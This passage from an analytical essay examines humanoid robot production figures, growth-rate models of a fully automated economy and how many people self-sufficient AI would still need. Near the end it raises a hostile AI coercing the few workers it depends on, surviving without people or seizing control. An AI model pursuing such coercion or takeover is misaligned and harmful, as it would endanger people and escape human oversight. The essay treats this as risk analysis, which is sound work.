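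Each robot has more than 2,000 screws of over 50 types, according to 张 and 刘's Chinese-language report *每10分钟下线1台 机器人造机器人！优必选超级智慧工厂年规划产能超万台* (2026). To finish one robot every ten minutes, the factory has to drive more than three screws a second. An automatic system supplies the screws, sets the turning force and records the result, which prevents any from being missed or left loose. The company's description leaves unclear how often a person holds the tool.

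A factory's stated production speed does not always match its stated capacity. UBTECH's Liuzhou plant is planned to make 10,000 robots a year. At ten minutes each, that would take about 1,670 hours, or 208 eight-hour shifts, and running day and night at that pace would produce over 52,000. Leju's line has the same yearly capacity but makes one robot every 30 minutes, so it would need 5,000 hours, or 20 hours a day for 250 days. Ten minutes may be UBTECH's best pace rather than its usual one, or the company may intend to run a single shift, though a factory that needed no workers would have little reason to stop at night if it had the orders.

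UBTECH sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026). At one robot every 10 minutes, the new production line could make that many in about 154 hours. Sözcü rightly treats both the interval and the line's capacity as design targets, and only a long period of full production can confirm them.

Xinhua's *A peek inside China's fast-growing robot production line* (2026) reports that PrimeBOT, another Chinese maker, raised its assembly capacity from 10 to 240 robots a day in 37 days, and built its 10,000th humanoid two weeks after its 5,000th. Those figures do not quite match either, because 5,000 robots in two weeks is about 357 a day. The company may have expanded the line again or have other lines. Xinhua gives no staff numbers, and hiring more assemblers would be one way to grow that fast, so a sharp rise in output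 is weak evidence that robots are doing the work.

UBTECH has not fully published how often people step in to help its robots or what maintenance costs, according to Kiến Thức's *Trung Quốc xây nhà máy 10.000 robot mỗi năm*. The same report gives a 75% success rate for a UBTECH research system that unloads goods in a laboratory. If the robots at Liuzhou did no better, one load in four would need a person's help or another attempt. They probably do better, because a factory can present its boxes the same way every time.

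### Staffing the production of ten million humanoids a year

Denain and Rivière estimate that factories making ten million humanoids a year would need 40,000 to 120,000 operating staff. They did not count jobs on a line. They worked from floor area, in four steps:

1. The American company Agility Robotics has a 70,000-square-foot factory, RoboFab, with a target of 10,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière assume that it could really make 60% of that, or about 0.09 robots per square foot. Car plants make about 0.1 cars.
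2. At that density, ten million robots need around 110 million square feet, or roughly 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas.
3. Building one such factory takes about 2,000 people, so building 20 takes 40,000.
4. Battery plants need about as many people to run them as to build them, and car plants need two to three times as many. That gives 40,000 at the low end and 80,000 to 120,000 at the high end.

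The estimated density seems about right. UBTECH's plant covers 14,000 square metres (151,000 square feet), so its planned output is 0.07 robots per square foot. The staffing estimate is more doubtful because, if each person works 2,000 hours a year, it leaves only 8 to 24 hours of labour per robot, including supervision, testing and repairs to the factory's own machines.

Agility plans to employ 500 people at RoboFab. With the same number of people per square foot, making ten million robots would take nearly 800,000 workers. Denain and Rivière acknowledge that RoboFab implies a figure above their range of 40,000 to 120,000, but discount it because a larger factory would use its staff more efficiently. That is fair, but Tesla's Texas plant is already very large and has employed about 20,000 people in recent years, so 20 such plants would employ 400,000. Tesla also makes batteries there, which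 explains part of the difference. A few hundred thousand workers seems at least as plausible as their range, unless robots do much of the assembly themselves.

Either number is small for the world economy. China alone has over 100 million manufacturing workers. Denain and Rivière expect most of the jobs to need little advanced training, so companies could train people while the factories were being built. A shortage of assemblers is therefore unlikely to limit robot production for long.

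However, the estimate leaves out most of the labour behind a robot because it covers only final assembly, not parts suppliers. In the American car industry, parts makers employ nearly twice as many people as assembly plants, and that count excludes workers in steelworks, mines and foreign parts factories.

Maintaining the robots could take even more people. If ten million humanoids needed technicians at the same rate as Amazon's Shreveport warehouse, one for every six robots, they would need about 1.7 million. Ten million is only one year's production, so the number of technicians would rise each year as the fleet grew, while the assembly workforce stayed the same. Teaching robots to repair one another would therefore save far more human labour than automating the last 8% of an assembly line.

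## How fast machines could multiply without human labour

If robots did all of this work, including their own repairs, the number of machines would depend on how quickly existing factories, mines and power stations could produce new ones, and no longer on how many people could build and maintain them. Economists can estimate that speed from records of what each industry buys, if they assume that machines can do every job.

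### Input-output tables and the von Neumann growth rate

An input-output table records what every industry in an economy buys from every other industry. For example, it shows how much electricity, ore and machinery aluminium smelters buy, and how much aluminium aircraft makers buy. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. According to Binder, he used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and was right to within a couple of percentage points.

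Other tables show how much equipment and how many buildings each industry has, and how fast they wear out. With all these tables, economists can calculate how fast an economy could grow if it used everything it produced to expand. John von Neumann, who also designed the self-copying machine, worked out the method in the 1930s. The fastest steady rate is called the von Neumann growth rate.

Imagine an economy with 100 identical machines and two industries. A machine in the steel industry makes 40 tonnes of steel a year. A machine in the machine-building industry makes one new machine a year, using 10 tonnes of steel. One machine in ten wears out each year.

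1. If 20 machines make steel, they produce 20 × 40 = 800 tonnes a year.
2. The other 80 build 80 new machines a year, which takes 80 × 10 = 800 tonnes of steel.
3. Ten machines wear out, so the economy gains 70 machines a year for every 100 it has. Its growth rate is 0.70 a year.

Doubling time = 0.693 ÷ growth rate = 0.693 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 0.99 years

The number 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. The formula assumes that each new machine starts work at once, so after a year there are about 201 machines instead of 170.

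The economy grows fastest, at 0.70 a year, when 20 machines make steel and 80 build machines. This maximum is its von Neumann growth rate. If half the machines made steel, three-quarters of the steel would go unused and growth would fall to 0.40 a year. If only ten made steel, the builders would run short of it and growth would fall to 0.30. If wear doubled to 20% a year, the maximum rate would fall to 0.60 and the doubling time would rise to about 14 months.

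The calculation for a real economy has hundreds of industries, but the same balance has to hold for each product:

Output = inputs used up + replacements for worn-out capital + growth rate × capital

In matrix form this is x = Ax + Dx + gKx, where x is the list of outputs, g is the growth rate, and the tables A, D and K give the inputs, replacements and capital that each industry needs per dollar of output. A computer finds the mix of industries that satisfies the equation and grows fastest.

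QuantEcon's *Von Neumann Growth Model (and a Generalization)* sets out the formal version, which assumes that the economy produces every good it uses. Today's economy doesn't meet that condition because it depends on human labour, which factories don't produce. A robot economy would meet it only with full closure. The method therefore assumes closure and calculates how fast a closed system could grow.

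### Binder's ceiling for a fully automated economy

Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) applies this method to 2017 data on 398 American industries. He assumes that robots and AI can do every job but that technology is otherwise unchanged. To replace the workers, he adds an industry that makes robots and another that supplies computing.

A robot body in his central case costs $30,000. If it works around the clock and replaces labour worth $30 an hour, it pays for itself in about six weeks:

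$30,000 ÷ ($30 × 24 hours) ≈ 42 days

Computing is cheaper still. Binder assumes that one server, costing $425,000 including its share of the data centre, can replace about 130 workers. That figure depends on an estimate of the human brain's computing power, for which the highest plausible value is 10,000 times the lowest.

If factories run day and night, as in a wartime emergency, the central estimate of the growth rate is 0.79 a year, or a doubling every ten and a half months. Free labour would raise it only to 0.85. At today's working hours, the central estimate would be 0.56. The table shows how the growth rate changes when Binder varies one assumption at a time.

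| Change to the central case | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Robots and computing cost ten times as much | 0.46 | 1.5 years |
| Mines and oil wells need twice as much equipment | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
| Mines and oil wells need ten times as much equipment | 0.32 | 2.2 years |
| Average delay of six months for buildings and five weeks for equipment | 0.66 | 1.1 years |
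| Average delay of two years for buildings and six months for equipment | 0.46 | 1.5 years |
| Electricity replaces fossil fuels, from solar panels with four hours of batteries | 0.45 | 1.5 years |
| Electricity replaces fossil fuels, from nuclear plants | 0.50 | 1.4 years |

With twice the mining equipment, a six-month delay for buildings and a one-month delay for other goods, the growth rate is 0.59 a year and the economy doubles every 14 months. If people also consume the share of output that is optimal in a standard economic model of saving, the rate falls to 0.32, or a doubling every 2.2 years. Machines in a world without people would have no consumers to supply, so 0.59 is the more relevant figure for self-sufficient AI.

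Binder's results show that a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would cut the growth rate by about 40%, though he writes in his later article that it would not affect the rate significantly. The economy would still double every year and a half, far faster than any economy in history.

The tenfold case also gives a rough idea of what would happen if robots wore out quickly. At a growth rate of 0.46, a $300,000 robot costs about $138,000 a year in lost growth on the money tied up in it, plus $45,000 in wear if it loses 15% of its value each year, for a total of about $183,000. A $30,000 robot that lasted only two months would cost about the same, at $180,000 a year for replacements. So fragile robots would slow this economy but not stop it, as long as machines could make the replacements.

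Ore would be a minor problem at first but a larger one later. Mined copper ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% today. Binder estimates that it would contain 0.15% by the time the economy was ten times larger. Below about 0.1%, the copper is locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting it might take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. If the economy doubled every 14 months, it would reach ten times its present size in about four years. By then it could use aluminium for most wiring, since an aluminium cable is thicker than a copper one carrying the same current but weighs half as much.

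Oil would run short sooner, because building an economy four times as large would use up most of the reserves. Coal would last much longer, but burning that much would be catastrophic for the climate. Switching to solar or nuclear power therefore matters more than the supply of metals. The solar figure is probably too high, because four hours of batteries would not keep factories running all night.

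Unfinished buildings tie up capital, just as unfinished chip plants do. But builders spend the money gradually, so the average delay between spending and completion is about half the construction time. The two-year delay in the table corresponds to a construction time of about four years.

Binder also repeated the calculation for other rich countries, using less detailed data and assuming free labour. Excluding Britain and Ireland, whose data were unreliable, the rates ranged from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France. The result is therefore not unique to the United States, though every figure depends on the same assumption of full automation.

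### The slower start and the faster finish

Today's economy has the wrong mix of industries to grow at these rates. It consumes about four-fifths of its output, and most of its investment only replaces what has worn out, because extra factories would have no workers. At the fastest growth rate, machinery would make up 17% of output instead of 1%, construction almost 20% instead of 5%, and robots only 1.4%.

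Binder modelled the transition with 71 broader industries, starting on the day full automation becomes possible. Electricity generation, which is already large and needs a lot of equipment to expand, would double in about four years and again in another two. The number of robots would rise from almost none to tens of millions within a few years. The model keeps people's living standards at or above today's level.

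He also tested whether the economy could grow faster by cannibalising what it already has, such as houses, shops and offices. This saved a few months at most, because people were still using most of the buildings and a house is of little use for building a factory. Without people, the buildings would be empty, but most would still be unsuitable.

Even if a machine economy started at one-thousandth the size of today's economy, it would match today's economy after ten doublings, or about 12 years at 14 months each. But however small it started, it would need every essential industry, or it would still depend on human factories for the parts it could not make.

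In the third part of the series, Binder allowed production methods to change, but only to methods that exist today or existed in the past. Factories without people need no offices, canteens or driver's cabs. Machines can also be cheaper and less durable, because a machine that lasts 30 years would be a tiny part of the growing economy for most of its life. Old methods can be better than new ones where labour is cheap. A steel mill from 1947 employed more people than a modern one but needed less machinery for each tonne of steel, so with robots as workers it would reproduce faster.

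Together, these changes give growth rates of 1 to 2 a year, or doubling times of four to eight months. Removing offices is a safe assumption. The gains from flimsier machines and older methods are much less certain, because nobody has designed a modern economy around them.

### Davidson and Hadshar's estimate

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, estimates the initial doubling time of robots in two simpler ways. One starts from the value American factories add each year, which was about 48 cents per dollar of their buildings and equipment in 2022. At that rate, factories would take about two years to produce new capital worth as much as they are. If they reinvested continuously, their capital would double in about 1.4 years, ignoring wear. Davidson and Hadshar then assume that superhuman AI managers could make factories two to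 four times as productive, which gives a doubling time of about a year or less.

Davidson and Hadshar put less weight on their other method, which starts from a robot's earnings. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and twice as productively would earn $240,000, enough to pay for a $100,000 robot in five months. But the price of a robot includes only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it, because owners spread that cost over many years. To double production in a few months, somebody would have to build new factories at once. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen the estimate to one or two years, then shorten it to about one year because AI would replace expensive engineers and managers.

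The time a robot takes to earn back its price is different from the time it takes to make another. Binder's $30,000 robot pays for itself in six weeks, but the economy he describes takes 14 months to double, because its mines, power stations and machine tools have to double too. Robots would also earn much less than today's wages once there were hundreds of millions of them.

The factory method avoids the problem with wages but leaves out most of the supply chain. It counts the equipment in factories and assumes that factories can buy as much ore and electricity as they need. Binder includes those industries and finds that power generation is one of the slowest to expand. But he leaves out the gains from better management that Davidson and Hadshar include, so the two estimates agree partly because their differences cancel out. The estimates are also not fully independent, because Davidson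 and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the factory method.

Both estimates describe the start of the process. Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots, as manufacturers learn to make them more cheaply. They argue that doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks, because fruit fly populations can double in days. But fruit flies don't have to make industrial equipment such as turbines, so the comparison shows only that small, complex things can copy themselves quickly.

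### How fast robot production is growing

Factories that depend on human workers have already increased robot production quickly, though mostly from a small base. Denain and Rivière estimated the world's robot output in 2025 and how fast it had been doubling.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
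| Industrial arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Humanoid production has doubled faster than the whole economy could in Binder's central case. This does not contradict his result, because a small industry can take workers, parts and electricity from other industries, while a whole economy has no outside supplier.

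Before the Second World War changed demand, American output of fighter planes was growing by a factor of 1.25 a year. It then grew by a factor of 2.8 a year, doubling about every eight months, as car factories switched to military work. Tank output grew by a factor of 4.5 a year. In the cases most like robotics, Denain and Rivière found that a sudden rise in demand multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. A similar rise could cut the doubling time for robotic arms, drones and wheeled robots to between 10 and 16 months.

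The latest figures show humanoid production still rising fast. IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026), a Chinese report on data from the research company Counterpoint, says makers shipped more than 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter of 2026, about as many as in all of 2025. Shipments for the first nine months passed 38,000.

Other counts of humanoid robot shipments differ widely. For the first half of 2026, Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) gives more than 22,000, while Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). A Chinese industry report put China's shipments alone at more than 40,000, according to 世界新聞網's *全球人形機器人 中包辦97%產量 研究報告：前5強都中企* (2026). Counterpoint expected more than 50,000 for the full year,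 compared with 16,000 in 2025, which would mean doubling about every seven months.

Only 13% of shipments of these robots in the first half of the year went to manufacturing, while more than 60% went to entertainment, research and the collection of training data, Counterpoint Research found. Most of the growth in the third quarter came from places such as theme parks and shops, while factory and warehouse robots were still at the proof-of-concept stage, IT之家 reports. The rise in production is therefore good evidence that people can expand robot factories quickly, but it provides almost no evidence that robots can do the same.

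Elon Musk wants Tesla to make 20,000 Optimus robots a week by the end of 2027, according to ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026). That is about a million a year, five times what Denain and Rivière projected for all humanoid makers combined by then. Musk expects production to start slowly, and Tesla has not said how many robots it is making now, according to iProfesional's *Musk quiere 20.000 robots Optimus por semana* (2026).

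Building a new factory takes months or years even when money is plentiful. Denain and Rivière give 6 to 9 months as the fastest realistic time in China, where 10 to 12 is more usual, and at least two years in most Western countries. Converting a car plant can be quicker, at 6 to 10 months in the United States. Tesla's conversion at Fremont fits that range. The company stopped making cars on the line in spring 2026, cleared the old equipment in 46 days, according to Teslarati, and had started making robots there by October.

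Denain and Rivière think that if robots became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027 and demand surged, humanoid production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible if makers of precision reducers also expand aggressively. Forecasts that don't assume such a surge are much lower. Smart Analytics Global expects half a million in 2030, and the market research company IDC (2026) forecast just over 510,000.

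In Binder's model, the total number of robots reaches about 20 million roughly four years after full automation. That is broadly in line with the upper part of Denain and Rivière's range, though they assume that human engineers and workers run the factories. Their figures make the first few years of Binder's transition more believable, but can't be used to test the later years, when robots would also have to expand the mines and power stations.

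### What the growth rates assume

A table that measures inputs in dollars can hide a shortage of a single part. Suppose every machine in the two-industry economy also needs one special bearing, and suppliers can make only 40 bearings a year. The economy can then build only 40 machines a year. Once it has 400 machines, 40 wear out each year, and the new machines are just enough to replace them, so growth stops. If the table counted bearings as part of the steel industry, it would still show a growth rate of 0.70.

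Binder uses 398 industries, but the figures for buildings and equipment cover only about 70 broader groups, so each industry gets its group's average. Binder therefore treats a chip plant as needing the same capital per dollar of output as makers of much simpler electronics. The robot industry in the analysis is a blend of machinery, electronics, cars and electrical equipment, with no separate entry for precision reducers or finger motors. The tables also treat an imported lithography machine as though American companies had made it by their own methods.

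This does not show that the growth rate is too high by any particular amount. If production of every essential part can expand at the same pace, the averages are good enough, and errors about individual industries may partly cancel out. Dollar tables cannot show whether production can expand this evenly, but a parts list like Denain and Rivière's at least helps identify which parts to check.

The case that money can shorten lead times is stronger. Tesla's Shanghai car factory took 168 days to build and made its first trial cars eight months after work began, while similar projects in the West take two years or more. Much of the wait for a transformer is time in a queue, which more factories would shorten. Binder's results also don't depend on very fast construction, since the economy would still double in about a year and a half even if buildings took four years to construct.

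Starting an industry from almost nothing is harder. The United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry during the Second World War, despite the urgency and huge government spending. Extra money can pay for many such projects at once, but it cannot shorten every step, because concrete has to cure and a new chip plant has to run wafers for months before most of its chips work.

Full automation is the assumption that matters most. Binder argues for it independently of the tables, on the grounds that an AI system able to do every remote job would already have the spatial reasoning and real-time control needed to operate a robot. This argument is reasonable as far as control is concerned, but it does not address Lee's and Brooks's doubts about robots' bodies.

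A high growth rate under full automation is not evidence that full automation is near. If each machine in the two-industry economy needed one human operator and there were only 100 operators, the 101st machine would stand idle. If the number of operators grew by 1% a year, the economy would grow by 1% a year. The von Neumann growth rate calculated without operators would still be 0.70, but it would give no indication of when operators might become unnecessary. A forum user who shared Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), similarly commented that Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

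The calculation does show how much could depend on the last human jobs. The economists Jones and Tonetti use the term "weak links" for tasks that hold back total output when machines improve at everything else. The example economy has 100 operators for 100 machines, so it can barely grow if each machine needs its own operator. If one operator could look after 50 machines, the economy could grow 50-fold before running short of people, which would take less than six years at one doubling a year.

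## How many people a machine economy would still need

The remaining human requirement is the smallest group of people who could keep a machine economy running indefinitely. Self-sufficient AI would need no one, but an economy in which one operator looks after 50 machines still needs operators. A full description of the requirement would give the number of people, their skills and their locations.

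The number of people needed depends on total output as well as on the share of tasks that machines do. The Windows on Theory blog post *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) puts the American labour force at about 160 million. If machines did 95% of the work and output stayed the same, the other 5% would occupy 8 million people. If output then grew 20-fold by the same methods, machines would still do 95% of the work, but the rest would occupy all 160 million people.

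A count of today's jobs would not show how many people a machine economy would need. A power station with 100 staff might run for a year with 20, and one of those 20 might be the only person who knows how to reset a particular switch. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra predicts an ambiguous period when people still do odd tasks along the supply chain for AI and nobody is sure how hard they would be to replace. Those people would also need food, housing and medical care. Unless machines provided these, the economy would need farmers, builders and nurses too.

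### How much a bottleneck limits growth

Suppose a product takes 100 hours of work and machines take over 95 of them. If everyone moves to the five hours that remain, the same workforce can make 20 times as many products. In general, if machines do a share X of the work:

Largest possible output, as a multiple of today's = 1 ÷ (1 − X)

The blog post takes this formula from a model by the economist Ben Jones. Software makes up about 2% of the economy, so automating all of it would raise total output by at most about 2%. Cognitive work makes up at least 30%, so automating all of it could raise output by about 42%, or 3.5% a year if the change took a decade.

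These limits assume that the machines are infinitely productive. If people still do a share ρ of the work, and machines are λ times as productive as people at the rest, the formula becomes:

Output, as a multiple of today's = 1 ÷ (ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ λ)

| Share of work people still do | Machines 10 times as productive | Machines 100 times as productive | No limit on machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
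| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

A machine economy could make up for slow machines by building more of them, but it could not build more people, so the last column is the relevant one in the long run.

Binder uses the same arithmetic to argue that the last human tasks would not matter much. If people must still handle one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 can help with it, so production can grow 20-fold before it runs short of people. That would take about five years if production doubled every 14 months. Binder expects that someone will probably have worked out how to automate the remaining tasks by then.

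His argument works only if the freed workers can do the remaining work. Suppose five workers in 100 already do it and only 15 others can learn it in time. Output can then rise fourfold instead of 20-fold. This limit is serious if the remaining tasks need years of training, but small if almost anybody can do them.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, model what happens if people always have to do a small set of tasks. Growth eventually falls to the slow rate at which people themselves become more productive, however good the machines are. Even in their main simulation, output per person is only 4% above its previous trend after 20 years and 19% after 40. They call these results very preliminary, partly because they estimated past rates of automation by asking ChatGPT. They also fitted the model to the past 70 years, whereas Binder starts from the point when machines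 can already do nearly everything. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how fast machines will take over the remaining tasks.

In the blog post's faster scenario, the share of tasks that people do halves every six months, so machines go from doing half of all tasks to about 97% in two years. In its slower scenario, machines take over 9% of the remaining tasks each year, and the same change takes 29 years. The post calls the faster scenario extremely aggressive because that scenario ignores the time companies take to adopt new technology. Over the past 80 years, the share of automated tasks has grown slowly and steadily.

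At either speed, some tasks would still be left to people, and AI would not be self-sufficient until machines did those too. In Kellogg Insight's *To Thrive Alongside AI, Find the Bottlenecks*, Ben Jones argues from the history of innovation that automation always creates bottlenecks that only people can clear. But most past machines could do only a few kinds of work, so this history is weaker evidence about robots that could learn almost any job.

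### When part of an economy can grow alone

Some human work is unnecessary for a machine economy. Restrepo (2025) distinguishes bottleneck work, which is essential for unhindered growth, from supplementary work, which is not. Repairing transformers is bottleneck work because machines could not keep growing in number without it, while cutting hair is supplementary.

*The economy is a graph not a pipeline*, a manufacturing engineer's January 2026 reply to the blog post, uses this difference to argue for fast growth. Steel production can rise tenfold without ten times as many lawsuits or medical appointments. The engineer imagines a core of automated mines and factories that makes most of what it needs and buys the rest, such as semiconductors and rare earths. This core could keep growing even if every hospital still needed human doctors.

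One commenter objected that the economy is too interconnected to split this way, because almost everything is within three steps of steel, concrete or copper wire. On this view, a self-contained industrial settlement in the Australian outback would need an economy as large as a big country's. Econlib's *The supply web* supports this view, quoting one writer who compares production to a tangled web and another who says that nearly every productive business is connected to every other. The engineer agreed that the core would need to be very big, but expected it to be far smaller than today's manufacturing, most of which makes consumer goods. The engineer also conceded that the 1/(1 − X) limit would hold until the core's supply chains closed.

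If the supply of suitable workers is fixed, the limit applies to any group of industries that needs human work in proportion to its output, but not to a group that needs no human work, even if people do most of the work elsewhere. A core that still buys some parts from human factories is in between. As with vitamin parts, if it starts by buying 0.1% of the world's supply of a part, it can double about ten times before it needs the whole supply. After that, it must make the part itself, find a substitute or stop growing.

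Binder's *The AI industrial explosion part 2* includes a simple model of such a core. If investors put 13% of economic output into it each year, it would match the existing economy in about five years. If they put in only 0.1%, it would take about 12 years, so starting small would add only about seven years. But the model assumes that robots already do all the work in the core, so it cannot show how the core would replace its last human workers. The economists Trammell and Korinek make the same condition explicit, finding that growth would rise dramatically if machines took over all of production and could copy themselves.

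Part of the dispute comes from measuring different things. Gross domestic product (GDP) values goods at their prices. If machines made steel almost for free, each tonne would add very little to GDP, and doctors' fees would make up a larger share of it. The formula's limit on GDP could then hold even as steel output rose a hundredfold. Binder measures physical output, which is the better measure for machines that have to build and repair themselves.

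### Why the last 1% could take many people

In conversation with Lee, Cotra suggested that a civilisation of AI systems with millions of robots might need only thousands of people. Lee disagreed because he expects robots to do 99% of many jobs, with a person present for the 1% they cannot do. These jobs are in mines, on telephone poles and in crawl spaces around the world, so a few thousand people in one town could not cover them all. He did not know whether the number of people needed would be in the millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions.

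An invented example shows how much this scattering could matter. Suppose that a machine economy has 200,000 mines, factories, power stations and other sites. Each needs 15 minutes of human help a day, at unpredictable times. The work itself comes to 350,000 hours a week, enough to occupy 8,750 people for 40 hours each. But if somebody has to be at every site day and night, covering the 168 hours in a week takes 4.2 people per site:

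200,000 sites × 168 hours ÷ 40 hours = 840,000 people

That is 96 times as many people, and they would spend about 99% of their shifts waiting.

| Arrangement | People needed |
|---|---|
| Three different specialists always at every site | 2,520,000 |
| One person always at every site | 840,000 |
| One person always on call for each group of 20 sites | 42,000 |
| No waiting or travelling | 8,750 |

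Sharing workers between sites makes the biggest difference to how many people are needed. Twenty sites together need five hours of work a day, which leaves 19 hours for travel, so sharing could work if the sites were close together and repairs could wait. Waiting would be easier with a spare machine at each site. Remote mines would still need their own staff, and the shared workers would spend much of their time travelling, as do the contractors who go out to stranded robotaxis.

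Better robots might not replace many people until they could do the whole job. If they cut the human work at each site from 15 minutes a day to five, but someone still had to be there at all times, the economy would need the same 840,000 people. If the number of sites doubled, it would need twice as many. Lee expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of a job, hire someone for the rest and then expand the whole system. The number of people needed could then rise even as their share of the work fell.

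Some of Lee's examples matter less to machines than to people. Many of the fibre-optic cables in crawl spaces connect homes, which a machine economy could ignore. It could also close small mines and depend on a few large ones. Lee was describing the needs of a modern civilisation with all its different products, so his total is probably too high for machines that only have to sustain themselves. His main point still holds for long power lines and for any mineral that comes from only a few remote places.

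### Unskilled workers with cameras and earpieces

The people who remained might not need to be experts. Cotra described a weaker milestone than self-sufficiency, in which the people who sustain the AI systems do unskilled physical work. They wear head-mounted cameras, and an AI system tells them what to do through earpieces. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything at a reasonable cost, though he hopes people would refuse to live that way.

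Davidson and Hadshar estimate how much such direction could achieve in their note for Forethought. Workers would wear sensors, such as phones with cameras and microphones. AI systems would advise each worker in real time, use the recordings to improve whole factories, and coordinate large projects as conditions changed. Davidson and Hadshar multiply three gains:

- About 2 times from better individual work. Studies of mostly manual jobs suggest that the very best workers produce 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as the average.
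- About 3 times from better organisation. Top firms are roughly 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as average ones.
- About 2 times from extra manual workers, as people whose office jobs AI has taken over move to physical work.

The product is 12, which they round to a tenfold rise in physical output. They describe the note as rough and say they are uncertain about each factor. Top firms may do well partly because they employ better workers, in which case multiplying the first two gains counts the same advantage twice. The estimate for individuals is based on a normal (bell-shaped) distribution of productivity, so it could be too low if a few workers are many times better than average.

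A shortage of equipment and energy is a bigger problem for the estimate. Forethought's summary suggests that output could rise tenfold within a few years, but that would require far more ore, machinery and electricity. In Binder's model, electricity generation takes about five to eight years to grow eightfold even when robots do all the work. Human workers directed by AI through earpieces could hardly expand it faster, so a tenfold rise across the whole economy would probably take longer than Davidson and Hadshar suggest.

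AI direction would also reduce the number of people needed by a smaller factor than it raised output, because one of the three gains in output comes from using more people. Output per person would rise about sixfold, so an economy that kept its output constant would need about a sixth as many workers. This saving would not apply to workers who have to be on site in case something breaks.

If each of those workers could do three specialists' jobs by following instructions through an earpiece, the hypothetical economy would need 840,000 people instead of 2.5 million. This works best for tasks such as finding the right valve or swapping a module. Welding a pipe also takes a steady hand, which a beginner may lack even with perfect instructions.

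### Two forecasts and what would change them

Cotra wrote in January 2026 that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median forecast is 50 years, and he sees a 10% or 20% chance that it will never happen.

Cotra and Lee differ partly over routes that need no humanoid robots. Cotra gives some weight to the possibility that superintelligent AI systems could direct laboratory research and develop tiny machines that copy themselves. Lee accepts that sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find some such route, but thinks it could take decades. He compares the problem to flight, where engineers can build airliners but are nowhere near building a machine that matches a bird's energy efficiency and can land on a branch.

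Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from the first robot with a human's abilities to 100 million or a billion affordable, easily repaired ones. Simple extrapolation gives a similar answer. If makers produced 50,000 humanoids in 2026 and doubled output every year, they would be making 100 million a year after 11 years and a billion a year after a little over 14. Lee agrees that production usually follows a predictable trend once it is under way, but he doubts the trend has started because he does not think today's humanoids are good enough to count. He also considers durability and ease of repair much harder to predict. He says Waymo's software handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, but nobody could tell how long it would take to reach 99.99%.

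When Clara Collier asked what they would watch over the next two or three years, their answers overlapped.

| What to watch | Who named it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of humanoids made | Both | Rising fast, mostly for uses outside factories |
| Quality of robot hands | Cotra | Improving, but still fragile |
| Cost and ease of repair | Lee | Prices are falling, but companies publish little about repairs |
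| Robots' ability to cope with unfamiliar situations | Cotra | Weak outside the settings they trained in |
| Share of chip and power production that robots do | Cotra | Nobody has mapped the whole chain |

Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would suggest he was wrong. Production roughly tripled in 2026, which counts against him by that standard. But he also wanted to see companies put humanoids into a growing share of jobs, and few of the new robots do factory work yet.

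Videos of robots are a poor guide to their abilities. Epoch AI found that engineers have tuned the robots in most demonstrations for particular tasks and settings, and it warns against assuming that those skills will transfer. It estimates that typical robots are 3 to 10 times slower than people, but considers this a smaller obstacle because robots can work longer hours. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won't catch up* adds that some of the most impressive demonstrations rely on hidden human operators. Karol Hausman, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, told the newsletter that people, including him, are bad at judging which robot feats are difficult.

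Cotra and Lee would also interpret some evidence in opposite ways. If chip plants replaced most of their technicians with fixed robot arms but bought very few humanoids, Cotra would see progress because automation was spreading through the supply chain. Lee would take it as a sign that people were still essential, because he expects specialised robots to leave gaps that only a human or a very good humanoid can fill.

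A full count of the people still needed would show which of them was right, but nobody has made one. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people. Lee also guesses tens of millions, but for a future society in which AI makes all the decisions and people carry them out, so the two guesses do not confirm each other.

Researchers could make a first estimate by adding employment figures to an input-output table and calculating how many jobs each dollar spent on AI supports. This would count everyone who works in the supply chain today, including people the machines could run without. To count only the people the machines need, researchers would have to determine, at each site, how long the machines would keep running if a given worker left and whether anyone else could take over. Cotra wants researchers to track this number over time, because an AI system that needed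 only a thousand people might be able to coerce or recruit them all.

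## Whether dependence on people restrains a hostile AI

An AI system that needs people to maintain its hardware would endanger itself by killing them. If that danger were great enough, even a hostile AI might spare people for as long as it needed their work. But it might find a way to survive without them, or take control and keep the workers alive.

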